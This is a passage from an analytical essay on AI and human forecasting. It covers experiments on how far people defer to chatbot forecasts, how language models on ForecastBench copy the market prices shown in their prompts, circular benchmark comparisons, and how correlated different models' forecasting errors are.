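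Final forecasts were more accurate than first ones throughout the game. In the opening block, for example, average error fell from 69.4 to 45.6. But every participant saw some advice in every main round, so we can't tell how much they would have improved just by thinking again.

### A good assistant, a bad one and a weak one

The largest experiment tested accuracy rather than how far people moved their forecasts. For *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024; journal version 2025), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues recruited 1,152 people online on 21 November 2023 and analysed the 991 who passed an attention check and used the chatbot they were given. Participants forecast six figures for the end of December: the closing value of an American transport stock index, the closing dollar–rouble exchange rate, the number of migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean, the number of commercial flights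 in operation worldwide, the number of AI papers posted that month to a large preprint server, and the bitcoin network's computing power (hash rate).

Two groups used GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, without internet access. The researchers told one group's assistant to act as a superforecaster by starting from base rates, adjusting for the case at hand and stating its uncertainty. They told the other group's assistant to neglect base rates and be overconfident. The control group used DaVinci-003, a much weaker model, which was instructed not to forecast. Participants had to send at least one message and could then use the assistant as much as they liked, up to 25 messages.

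Schoenegger and colleagues scored forecasts by their error, so lower scores are better. They trimmed the most extreme errors and divided the rest by the spread of the control group's errors on the same question, to put questions about flights and roubles on the same scale.

| Error score | Weak control | Careful assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
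| Individuals, without the bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Medians, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Medians, without the bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, individuals with the careful assistant had 24% less error than the control group, and those with the overconfident assistant had 28% less. The difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The lack of a clear difference is surprising because the careful assistant's own forecasts were closer to the truth on every question. When the researchers asked the assistants directly for forecasts, the overconfident one overshot the number of migrants by 471% and the number of AI papers by 322%, while the careful one missed by 20% and 55%.

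The bitcoin question explains much of this. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that many participants confused the hash rate with bitcoin's price in dollars. The median answer in the overconfident assistant's group was five orders of magnitude higher than in the other groups, and happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the careful assistant cut individual error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. This analysis is exploratory because the researchers hadn't planned to drop the question, but excluding it is reasonable if many people misread it.

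Across all six questions, the overconfident assistant's group had the most accurate medians, and the careful assistant made no clear difference. With bitcoin excluded, the overconfident assistant nearly doubled the error of the medians, from 0.15 to 0.28, even though it still made individuals more accurate. The last section derived this pattern from theory.

A plausible reason is that few people know how many commercial flights operate on a given day, and someone guessing may be wrong by a factor of ten. The overconfident assistant's forecast for flights was 46% too high, but it would still make that person's forecast much more accurate. Wild guesses barely affect a median, so correcting them improves it little, while any bias that the assistant gives to everyone shifts it. The overconfident assistant's direct forecasts were too high on all six questions. Schoenegger and colleagues did not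 test this explanation, and people clearly didn't just copy the assistant. On flights, users of the overconfident assistant ended up more accurate than users of the careful one (0.03 against 0.15), although the careful assistant's own forecast was off by less than 4%.

The median rows are also somewhat ambiguous. Schoenegger and colleagues present them as the accuracy of median forecasts, but they describe taking the median of "each dependent variable", which could mean the median person's error. If half a group guesses 20 too high and half guesses 20 too low, the median person's error is 20, but the median forecast is exactly right. If the rows report the median person's error, the overconfident assistant made the typical person less accurate but helped those whose guesses were furthest off, and the study shows much less about crowds.

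The study also can't show whether forecasts bunched together, since it tested the accuracy of medians and not the spread around them. Participants gave no forecast before opening the chatbot, so nobody can calculate their weight of advice. The 24% and 28% are gains over people who also had a chatbot, but a weak one. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't rule out that people with no model would have done better, though they think it unlikely.

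The researchers had expected weaker forecasters to gain more, but the more and less skilled halves of the sample gained about equally. The skill test had only three probability questions, so it could separate the halves only crudely. In an earlier tournament, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than a constant forecast of 50%, but today's best systems are about level with superforecasters on ForecastBench. People would presumably gain more from those systems.

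There is also evidence from outside forecasting that individual and crowd accuracy can conflict. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice improved individual accuracy but could harm the crowd's.

### Managers, analysts and experts

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, found that AI advice can also make individuals less accurate. They showed about 300 managers and executives a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and asked each for a private forecast of the price a month later. Half then discussed the question with colleagues, and half consulted ChatGPT. Everyone could then revise their forecast. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more overconfident, and their forecasts got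 worse. Those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate.

But 300 people forecasting one share price over one month provide only one outcome. Had Nvidia's shares jumped that month, the same shift towards optimism would have looked like skill. The shift itself is better evidence than the loss of accuracy, and ChatGPT probably caused it by extending the steep rise on Nvidia's chart. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that language models project recent trends in share prices too far and are too optimistic, with confidence intervals that are too narrow. If ChatGPT did this for everybody, the executives would all have moved in the same direction, and averaging their forecasts wouldn't have corrected the error.

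Evidence from professional analysts points the other way. When Italy unexpectedly banned ChatGPT in 2023, economists compared Italian analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. According to the summary in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian analysts then issued fewer and less accurate forecasts than the foreign ones. The analysts may have used ChatGPT mainly to digest company reports, in which case the ban took away help with research rather than an AI forecast. The executives had only a chart and a chatbot, so they had little else to weigh against the chatbot's opinion.

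Retailers have tested AI forecasts on staff whose job is to predict sales. Fahse and colleagues studied a bakery business where AI support made next-day sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but also reduced total sales, according to a review by Chakravorti and colleagues. In a large field experiment by Revilla and colleagues, the AI's forecasts were best left unadjusted when demand was very uncertain and the horizon short, while people improved on them in stable markets with long horizons. So a fixed weight of advice can't be right for every question, even with the same people and the same AI.

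Chakravorti and colleagues put people and algorithms in the same prediction markets, where they traded on whether published social science findings would replicate. Each human trader had $25 per market, and each algorithmic agent had $500. The human traders saw prices that the algorithms had helped set, and could move those prices with their own trades. In most of the six fields, the mixed markets were at least as accurate as markets of algorithms alone, with exceptions in marketing and education. However, each field had only five findings, and because both groups moved the price, it can't be used to tell how far either deferred to the other.

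These experiments include almost no superforecasters or subject experts, the people whose independent judgment is most valuable to a crowd. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* came close to testing how they respond to AI forecasts. It asked both groups to forecast the results of a trial that tested whether language models help novices do laboratory biology. After they saw the results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk converged into a much narrower range. But none of the forecasts they saw came from an AI, and because they also saw the results, the forecasts alone may not explain the convergence.

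### Copying a number or arguing with it

An average weight of 0.5 can arise because everyone moves halfway to the AI's forecast, or because half the group adopts it and the other half ignores it. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, tried to distinguish such habits in a pilot with 77 people in Berkeley, California. Participants worked in teams of three but gave individual forecasts on live questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Some teams had no AI, and the others had one of four language models.

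People without a model had an average Brier score of 0.147. The models alone averaged 0.055, and the market scored 0.035. Ming sorted the 42 people who had a model by how they used it. The 24 who mostly adopted its answer scored 0.104. The nine who questioned it and built on its replies scored 0.038. The other nine used it to check a guess they had already made and scored 0.317, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Ming's notes suggest that using the model made these people surer of their first guesses, when it should have led them to question those guesses.

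The 42 people with a model averaged about 0.136, hardly better than those without one and far worse than the models alone. That comparison deserves more attention than the nine best scores, because Ming classified people's habits after the fact, so the habit may not have caused the score, and teammates who talk to each other are not independent data points. The questions were also live market contracts, and Ming describes nothing that would have stopped participants from looking up the market price, which would have given them a score about as good as those of the best nine.

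In a side experiment, Ming gave another 30 people a model that asked questions and refused to give answers. Those who would otherwise have copied the AI scored 0.149, the same as people with no AI. For them, at least, the benefit seems to have come from the AI's forecast rather than the conversation. This fits poorly with Schoenegger and colleagues' suggestion that the conversation itself helped their participants, but neither experiment was designed to resolve the question.

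*Confirmation bias* (2025), an experiment on supervising AI, recorded people's probabilities before and after they talked to a model about questions with known answers, not future events. On average, participants raised the probability they gave to the model's answer from 0.53 to 0.81. If the model's answer is treated as advice to say 100%, they gave that advice a weight of about 0.6, close to the fitted weights in the city game. The model was right 75% of the time, so 0.81 was slightly too high. The participants' final answers were right only 71% of the time, because they rejected the model's right answers more often than they corrected its wrong ones.

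This is a common result. According to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) reviewed experiments on many kinds of task and found that people with AI help outperformed people alone but did worse than the better of the person and the AI working separately. This suggests that someone who wants only the most accurate personal forecast would do better to override a strong AI less often.

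### Learning or anchoring?

A weight of 0.6 could mean that people recognised good evidence, or that any number on the screen would have shifted their forecasts. Psychologists isolate the second effect by using numbers that carry no evidence. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes an experiment by Englich and colleagues (2006) in which experienced legal professionals threw two dice before choosing a criminal sentence. Their sentences moved towards the number on the dice, even though it had no bearing on the case.

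Changing the order in which people see information is another way to separate the two, because someone who is only learning should reach the same estimate from the same facts in any order. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), participants saw a number either before or after the background information for an estimate. On average, the estimates of those who saw the number first were about 51% of the way from that number to the truth, compared with 68% for those who saw it last. If the number was 20 and the truth 100, those percentages correspond to estimates of about 61 and 74. The number was not an AI forecast, but there is no obvious reason to expect a different result with one.

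None of the experiments with AI forecasts separates learning from anchoring this cleanly. Schoenegger and colleagues varied the assistant's quality, which is the right kind of manipulation, but they didn't collect first forecasts, so they couldn't see whether people moved less towards the bad assistant's forecasts. Liu and Sinchaisri recorded first forecasts but didn't randomly vary how reliable a source was known to be. A test would need to record first forecasts, randomly vary the source's known reliability, and include a group that saw the AI's forecast before forming a view.

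That last group matters because it resembles ordinary use. Participants in the city game could anchor on a number they had committed to before seeing any advice, but a person who asks a chatbot for the odds of a ceasefire has no earlier forecast to anchor on. If order matters for AI forecasts as it did in *Bias by Necessity*, weights of 0.4 to 0.65 understate how much an AI's forecast influences people who see it first.

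## Do AI models forecast, or copy the human forecast they are shown?

Researchers can test how much a human forecast influences a language model by asking it the same question with and without the forecast in the prompt. Nothing carries over between fresh sessions, whereas a person can't unsee a number, so researchers get only one attempt. ForecastBench contains nearly three thousand pairs of model forecasts made with and without the human forecast. Models without search tools rely heavily on a market price when given one, and they would typically have scored even better by copying it exactly.

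### An early test with GPT-4 and Claude 2

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, reversed the usual experiment and gave human forecasts to AI models. They tested GPT-4 and Claude 2, two of the strongest models of 2023, on 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. One question was whether bitcoin would reach $40,000 before the new year. Each model first gave a probability range, and the researchers took the midpoint as its forecast. They then told the model the human crowd's median forecast and asked it to revise its own as it saw fit. They also told it about research suggesting that single forecasters find it hard to beat a crowd, but added that crowds are sometimes wrong. The model had to explain how it had balanced the risk of departing from the crowd against the risk of following a mistaken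 one.

| Average Brier score | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Revised forecast, after seeing the human median | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Simple average of model and human median | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Seeing the human median improved the models' scores by between 17% and 28%. Both models moved further when they had started further from the median, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.87 between the starting distance and the size of the move. Those correlations don't measure the weight of advice, because the correlation would be 1 whether a model always moved a tenth of the way to the median or nine tenths of the way.

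The models also gave narrower ranges when the human median fell inside their original range. GPT-4's range shrank from about 18 percentage points to 14, and Claude 2's from 12 to 8. This is sensible if the human forecast is independent evidence, but to the extent that the crowd and the model started from the same facts, it counts those facts twice.

In the bottom row of the table, averaging a model's initial forecast equally with the human median did better than letting either model decide how far to trust the crowd on each question. The margin is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than the reported p-values (0.011 and 0.001) suggest. Schoenegger and colleagues put each question to each model three times and treated the results as 93 separate observations, although the three runs share one outcome. They also don't report the Brier score of the human medians they showed the models, so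 we can't tell whether copying those medians would have beaten the average.

Schoenegger and colleagues did not test whether the models would change their forecasts when asked to reconsider without a new number, or with a made-up one. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from reconsidering the question. Some of the change in the forecasts could also have come from complying with a prompt that described crowds favorably, a possibility that Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge. The models probably did learn something from the human forecasts, because neither model could search the web and the human forecasters could read the news.

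### The price in the prompt

Every two weeks ForecastBench issues 500 questions, half of them from the platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. For these, it records the platform's probability (the "shown price") when it builds the question set, typically ten days before forecasts are due. On the "Tournament" leaderboard, models receive the shown price with the question, and developers may add search tools, extra training or anything else that helps. On the "Baseline" leaderboard, plain models answer without tools or the shown price.

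In October 2025, GPT-4.5 was the best model on the Tournament board's market questions, although several newer models had joined since its release. Bastani and colleagues looked into why and found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. Bastani and colleagues concluded that GPT-4.5 and several other models were copying the prices.

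The correlation is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because any two competent forecasters will agree closely on questions that are nearly settled. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of ForecastBench's public data, found that half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%. The exact matches and the half-point median are stronger evidence, as is the difference between the two boards. On market questions, models were improving by 0.036 Brier points a year on the Baseline board, where they don't see the price, but by only 0.015 on the Tournament board, where they do. We would expect this if the price supplied most of the accuracy on the Tournament board, since a better model adds little to a price that is already accurate.

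GPT-4.5 copied market prices that were less accurate than the newer ones available. Dominus calculates that, over 3,175 resolved questions, the prices shown to the model had a Brier score of 0.084, while the same platforms' prices on the day forecasts were due scored 0.077 (lower is better). A system with a web browser can look up the newer price, so removing prices from prompts wouldn't stop it from copying. Bastani and colleagues expect the line between the two leaderboards to blur as models learn to find the relevant markets unprompted.

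### What copying scores

In an analysis posted on a forum in August 2026, Dominus asked what a forecaster would score by just submitting the price it was shown. The answer follows from ForecastBench's scoring rule, but the leaderboard doesn't display it.

For each market question, the rule subtracts the squared error of the platform's price on the day the forecast was due from the forecaster's squared error, so submitting that day's price gives a difference of zero. The rule then adds back the average squared error of those prices, which was 0.0769 on 11 August, and converts the total to the index described earlier, 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Copying the due-date price therefore scores 100 × (1 − √0.0769), or 72.3. The shown price is older, and its average squared error is 0.0076 higher, so copying it scores 100 × (1 − √0.0845), or 70.93, which Dominus calls the copier line.

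| Forecaster or strategy | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | about 50 |
| ForecastBench's plain models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's plain models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the shown price | 70.9 |
| Copying the due-date price | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The two rows for plain models come from an experiment built into the benchmark, in which the same models answered the same questions with and without the price. The price helped in 29 of 30 runs. After conversion back to Brier scores, seeing the price improved the models' score from about 0.235 to 0.102, while copying it would have given them 0.085. The models used most of the information in the price, but on balance their own adjustments to it made their forecasts less accurate.

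This is the best causal evidence available on how models treat a human forecast, because only the price differed between the two conditions. It is weak evidence about the strongest systems, because the figures are medians that include older models and none of the models could search for news. A model with no information about the past six months can add little to a forecast about next month, so it makes sense for it to defer to the human forecast.

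The superforecasters also saw the market price for all 90 market questions in their July 2024 exercise, and some of their written explanations refer to it. One reads, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." On the 57 questions that have resolved, their median forecast still beat the market, with a Brier score of 0.083 against 0.100 for the market price on the due date. Comparing superforecasters with AI systems on these questions therefore tests what each added to a price they both had, not their unaided judgment.

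The copier line needs recalculating for every date. The due-date line fell from 76.3 in April to 72.3 in August because the newly resolved questions had been harder for the markets. Over the same months, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they made no new forecasts. Their Brier score rose from 0.039, the figure implied by Good Judgment's April comparison, to 0.060. A reader who compared an AI system's August index with the superforecasters' April index would wrongly conclude that the system was far behind.

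### Does anyone beat the price?

For each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, Dominus resampled the questions 2,000 times to test whether the entry's average gap from the market could be luck. Because so many tests will produce some false positives, Dominus applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which here limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%. After correction, 442 entries did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better.

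Dominus describes this as losing to "the price they were handed", which overstates the result. The test uses the benchmark's adjusted score, which measures everyone against the due-date price, about ten days newer than the one in the prompt. A forecaster who copied the shown price would fall short by 0.0076 on average and, with enough questions, would count as significantly worse than the market. A fairer comparison is with the copier line of 70.93, the score for copying the shown price. Of 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 (75%) scored at or below that line, though this count has no significance test behind it. The other quarter scored higher, some possibly by looking up a newer price.

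The absence of winners is also weaker evidence against the systems than it seems, because small advantages over a market are very hard to detect. Suppose the market prices a question at 50% when the best possible estimate is 55%. A forecaster who answers 55% beats the market's Brier score by 0.0475 if the event happens and loses to it by 0.0525 if it doesn't. Her average gain is 0.0025, about a twentieth of the typical variation due to chance. She would need roughly 1,600 independent questions like this for her average gain to reach two standard errors. If the market were ten points off on every question, she would still need nearly 400. The largest ForecastBench entries have about 3,000 resolved market questions, and some have barely 50. Several systems could therefore have a modest edge without any of them passing the test.

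Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017) do beat the market if each is tested alone. Dominus argues that these p-values need no correction because other people had singled out both entries before the analysis. That argument works for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard from the start, though their result rests on 57 questions forecast on one day. It works less well for Cassi's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out in July because it had come top on market questions. Most of the data behind that ranking must also be in the August test, so the system was still selected partly for its performance on the data used to test it.

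The same data give a rough idea of how common close imitation is. Of 531 sets of forecasts, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price, and nine were above 0.99. One anonymous entry among the top 30 was within half a point of the market on 67% of its questions. Dominus claims only that these forecasts resemble prices. Outside developers don't publish their prompts, so a match could come from the price the model was shown, a newer price it found by searching, or an independent forecast of a nearly settled question.

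The average entry compares best with the market when the price is near 50%. This does not by itself show that AI systems have something to add when markets are uncertain, because someone who answered 50% to every question would produce the same pattern. They would match the market when the price was near 50% and do much worse when it was correctly near 0% or 100%.

Dominus's forum post was not formally reviewed, but its data and code are public, and anyone can derive the main figures from the scoring rule by arithmetic. The Institute had already disclosed most of the underlying facts, including the advantage of being shown the price. According to Dominus, the Institute plans to retire the Baseline board, which would make it harder to repeat the comparison with and without prices on new models.

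### Interest-rate decisions

On most of ForecastBench's questions, we can only infer from a system's forecasts that it used a market price. The *Financial Times* test on Federal Reserve decisions is useful because the AI explained its forecasts in writing. The newspaper compared the AI with market prices and superforecasters on decisions from November 2024 onwards. The fullest account comes from Good Judgment, whose own forecasters were compared with the AI. Harford, a columnist at the newspaper, also reports that the AI only matched the market.

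In its explanations, the AI called market trackers its "outside view". In forecasting, an outside view is usually a starting estimate taken from similar past cases, such as how often the Fed has cut rates when unemployment was rising. The forecaster then adjusts it for the details of the present case. A market price is a poor substitute because traders have already made that adjustment. If a model starts from the price and then lowers it because of a strong jobs report, it counts the report twice. Nobody has tested whether models do this, but it would explain how ForecastBench's plain models did worse than the market price they were shown.

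The *Financial Times* concluded that the system "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs". Improving on the market was possible, since an earlier analysis by the newspaper, summarised in Good Judgment's *Alternative data*, found superforecasters 30% more accurate than futures prices on Fed decisions in 2024–2025. The system did not just copy the market, but its own contribution made its forecast worse before the September 2025 cut, when it was less confident than the market.

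The Fed has eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test can have covered only about 14 decisions by July 2026, and traders can usually predict the decision by the final week. A tie over so few, mostly predictable decisions can't rule out a small advantage for either side.

The test was also a backtest, meaning the AI "forecast" decisions that had already been made. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to keep later knowledge out of such tests. A search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018, a year before Covid-19 was known, still featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology prominently. The newspaper had controls against such leaks. Any leak that got through should have helped the AI, so leakage can't explain its failure to beat the market, though it could have made the AI look better than it was.

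Good Judgment goes further and argues that an AI anchored to market trackers "structurally cannot" resist when a market overreacts. Its example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures traders swung towards the view that the Fed had finished raising rates, while superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. But the example involves no AI forecast. A system that reads a price can still give a different forecast, and the test shows only that this system did not do so profitably.

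### Why comparisons with a crowd can be circular

Paleka and colleagues argue that statements such as "the model matches human forecasters" can be circular even when no price appears in the prompt. Many questions stay on public platforms for years. People on Manifold began betting in May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and they explained their bets in the comments. A model trained or searching in 2025 could have had access to two years of those forecasts. Matching the human crowd would then be no evidence that the model could forecast.

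Circularity is stronger when a benchmark scores forecasts on questions that have not yet resolved. Paleka and colleagues note that ForecastBench has used the human crowd's current forecast as the standard for such questions. A system that looks up the crowd forecast and repeats it then gets a perfect score, whether or not the crowd is right. The problem is milder on resolved questions, because the Brier score of a model that copies still measures accuracy against actual outcomes, and anyone who acted on its forecasts would have done as well as the score implies. But the score doesn't establish the model's own forecasting ability, so it can't be used to predict how the model will do when there is nobody to copy.

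Their remedy is to score a model on its edge over the crowd. Human forecasters on these platforms can also see the crowd forecast, and their incentive is to improve on it, so Paleka and colleagues would hold models to the same standard. Benchmarks could then include the market price openly, even in backtests. If the crowd's forecast is *m*, the model's is *q*, and the best possible estimate is *p*, the model's expected edge in Brier score is

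(*m* − *p*)² − (*q* − *p*)²

A model that copies the crowd (*q* = *m*) has an edge of zero. A model has a positive edge only if its forecast is closer to *p* than the crowd's is, and that edge can't exceed the crowd's own error. ForecastBench's adjusted market score already works this way, but it uses the due-date price, and the price the model saw might be better.

Paleka and colleagues describe another problem with ranking models by their edge. Many questions about a given year depend on the same few events. In September 2024, a system forecasting American politics could have assumed that one candidate would win the presidency and answered every question about 2025 accordingly. It would have scored either very well or very badly, with about even odds, while a system that averaged over both possibilities would have scored somewhere in the middle. On a leaderboard with hundreds of entries,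 the top place is likely to go to a system that took such a gamble and won. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing systems over several separate periods and, ideally, letting them trade on live markets.

An edge score also doesn't measure independence. A model that forecasts independently and is exactly as accurate as the market has an edge of zero, the same as a model that copies the market. But averaging the market with the independent model would cancel some of their errors, while averaging it with the copier would change nothing. Even a model that is less accurate than the market can improve a combined forecast. Suppose the market's typical error is 10 points and the model's is 15. The model would get about 31% of the weight in the best combination if their errors were unrelated, and some weight as long as the correlation between their errors was below two thirds.

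The investment firm Bridgewater built a system called AIA Forecaster, which searches for news, reconciles the forecasts of several AI agents and corrects their tendency to hedge towards 50%. Flahavan reports in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* that the system was less accurate than the prices on busy prediction markets, but that combining its forecasts with the latest price was more accurate than using the price alone. A system that only copied the price could not have produced that improvement. An AI can therefore be less accurate than the price and still add information, so a benchmark that reports only whether the AI beats the price will undervalue some systems.

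### Is it wrong to use a good price?

One could reply that a forecaster's job is to be accurate, so ignoring a good price would be foolish. There is some reason to trust markets on interest rates. Bloomberg's *Kalshi Fed Forecasts Are as Good as Wall Street’s, Study Says* (2026) describes a working paper by three economists, one of them at the Fed, which found Kalshi's rate forecasts "roughly consistent" with those of professionals. When the Fed surprised Wall Street with an unusually large cut, Kalshi did better than the professionals. Angelo's *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions* (2026) reports on the same research. A company treasurer who wants the best estimate of next month's interest rate has no reason to prefer an AI that ignores Kalshi.

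The reply is right about individual forecasts, and ForecastBench's own numbers support it. The plain models scored 16 points higher with the price than without it, and they erred by using it too little or adjusting it badly. Superforecasters read the same prices and are not generally criticized for it.

But the treasurer can probably see the market price already. If it implies a 90% chance of a cut and an AI also gives 90%, she may take the agreement as confirmation and go above 90%. If the AI took its number from the market, she would be counting the same forecast twice and should stay at 90%. An AI that relies on market prices misleads only users who don't know it does so, which is a good reason for developers to report which crowd forecasts their systems read.

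The reply also doesn't help with questions that have no market price, which are where an AI forecaster would be most useful. Alexander points out that prediction markets cover only a small sample of general-interest questions. A charity can't look up a market price for whether a particular district will have a measles outbreak next spring, for example.

AI systems can forecast without a human forecast to copy. ForecastBench's dataset questions have no market price attached, and by July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's preliminary results showed 17 submissions ahead of the superforecasters on them. Those questions suit machines, because a system can do well by looking up data and working out base rates. A typical one asks whether the Philippines will have more riots than its recent average, and the prompt includes the current figure. The Spring 2026 Metaculus contest gives better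 evidence on one-off events. Its bots came close to matching professionals whose forecasts they couldn't see, though they could have found other people's forecasts of similar events online.

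## Do AI models and people make the same mistakes?

In summer 2026 the ten best Metaculus bots almost exactly tied with the Pros. The tie doesn't show whether the two groups made mistakes on the same questions, and averaging their forecasts helps only if they often made mistakes on different ones. The same is true of two AI models from different companies with similar scores.

Researchers usually measure shared mistakes with an error correlation. Spiro found a correlation of 0.77 between three companies' models. This indicates less overlap than it seems to, because models with no mistakes in common would have scored about 0.5 on the same questions.

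### Three models and 568 questions

Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the titles and backgrounds of 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The models had no search tools and answered each question with a single number. Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 or 0) from each forecast and correlated each pair of models' errors across the questions. The correlation was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Spiro concludes that the three models are effectively one forecaster with some noise.

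All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by an average of 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. Schoenegger and colleagues had already reported this tendency, which psychologists call acquiescence bias, in a group of 12 earlier models. But the models may instead have been hedging towards 50%, which makes forecasts too high on average when most of the events don't happen. Spiro doesn't report how many of the 568 events happened.

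Some of the models' training data probably included outcomes, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 questions on which all three models gave an extreme forecast and were right. The mean correlation barely changed, at 0.78. This filter removes shared successes and keeps shared failures, which biases the remaining sample towards common mistakes. It also leaves 414 questions on which the models did little or no better than answering 50% every time. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.25, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50% and 0.10 for the human crowd.

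### What an error correlation counts

Two forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even when they have no mistakes in common. Suppose two people forecast the probability that a fair coin lands heads, and each says 50% plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 15 points. Both forecasts are about 50 points too low when the coin lands heads and about 50 points too high when it lands tails. The coin contributes 0.25 to the variance of each person's error, and the noise contributes 0.15², or 0.0225. Only the coin's part is common to both, so their error correlation is 0.25 / 0.2725, or about 0.92.

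The same thing happens on any yes-or-no question that nobody can predict perfectly. Let V be the Brier score of a forecaster with all the available evidence, and let d be each person's typical distance from that forecaster's probability. If the two people's departures are unrelated, their error correlation is

V / (V + d²)

The human crowd's score on Spiro's 568 questions, 0.084, can serve as a rough value for V.

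| Two forecasters with no shared mistakes | Brier score of each | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips, departures of 15 points | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| Spiro's questions, departures of 10 points | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Spiro's questions, departures of 20 points | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| Spiro's questions, departures of 30 points | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Spiro's questions, departures of 58 points | 0.42 | 0.20 |

On this measure, the error correlation rises as forecasters get better. Almost all the error that remains between two excellent forecasters comes from chance in the outcomes, which affects them both. As AI models improved, they would therefore seem to be converging on the same mistakes even if they were only making fewer mistakes.

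Spiro's three models had an average Brier score of 0.175, which is close to the fourth row. Their errors had a correlation of 0.77, well above the 0.48 in that row, so the models did share some mistakes. Part of the 0.77 comes from the outcome, which isn't a mistake by any model, but Spiro's published scores and correlations allow a rough correction. If the crowd's score of 0.084 is removed as unavoidable error, the correlation between the models' remaining errors is about 0.5, or nearly 0.6 if their shared lean towards "yes" is included. The 0.77 leaves out that lean, the clearest mistake they had in common, because an ordinary correlation subtracts each model's average error first.

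The correction assumes that the crowd forecast about as well as anyone could have. If a perfectly informed forecaster would have scored 0.05, the corrected figure, including the lean, rises to about 0.7. The models also lacked recent news that the crowd could read. Missing the same news counts here as a shared mistake, though a search tool might fix it.

At a correlation of 0.6, three models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, slightly more than the 1.2 implied by the uncorrected figure. Still, "a single oracle" overstates how alike they are. The same published figures imply that any two of the models typically differed by 25 to 29 points (root mean square) on the same question, and that the average of all three would have beaten Claude, the best of them, with a Brier score of about 0.150 against 0.161.

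### The human comparison

Spiro compares the models' error correlation of 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the models' errors are about three to five times as correlated as people's. The human range comes from a 2014 paper by Mannes and colleagues, not from the people who answered these Metaculus questions, and the two figures are unlikely to be on the same scale. As the last row of the table shows, two people with no mistakes in common would have an error correlation of 0.2 on Spiro's questions only if each had a Brier score of about 0.42, which is far worse than answering 50% to every question. Metaculus users do much better than that, so Spiro's method would have given a high correlation for them too.

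A better measure would compare each forecast with the best estimate available at the time instead of with the outcome. A late market price could work, as long as the forecasters hadn't copied it. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* similarly measured how far people's forecasts of 48 sports matches were from the probabilities implied by betting odds. Errors in the odds affect the measured errors of both people being compared, but they are much smaller than the gap between a probability and a result.

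By that measure, people's errors can overlap a great deal. The average analytical judgment was 21 points from the odds, and the average of ten was 16 points away. If the ten people's errors had been unrelated, their average would have been within about 7 points. In the control group, the average of ten judgments was only 11% closer than a single judgment. If the errors were roughly bell-shaped, those figures imply correlations of about 0.55 for the analytical judgments and nearly 0.8 for the control group. For crowds that mixed analytical and intuitive judgments, the implied correlation is a little over 0.2. These estimates come from small crowds and have wide margins of error, but they cover almost the whole range from Spiro's human benchmark to Spiro's models, so it is doubtful that there is one human figure to compare AI with.

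### Do newer models overlap as much?

The three models in Spiro's study were far less accurate than the human crowd. By July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity with superforecasters, the leading systems were much better and could search the news. These changes could have increased or reduced the overlap in errors. Access to current news removes errors that models shared because they lacked it, but it may also lead them to share errors in the reporting.

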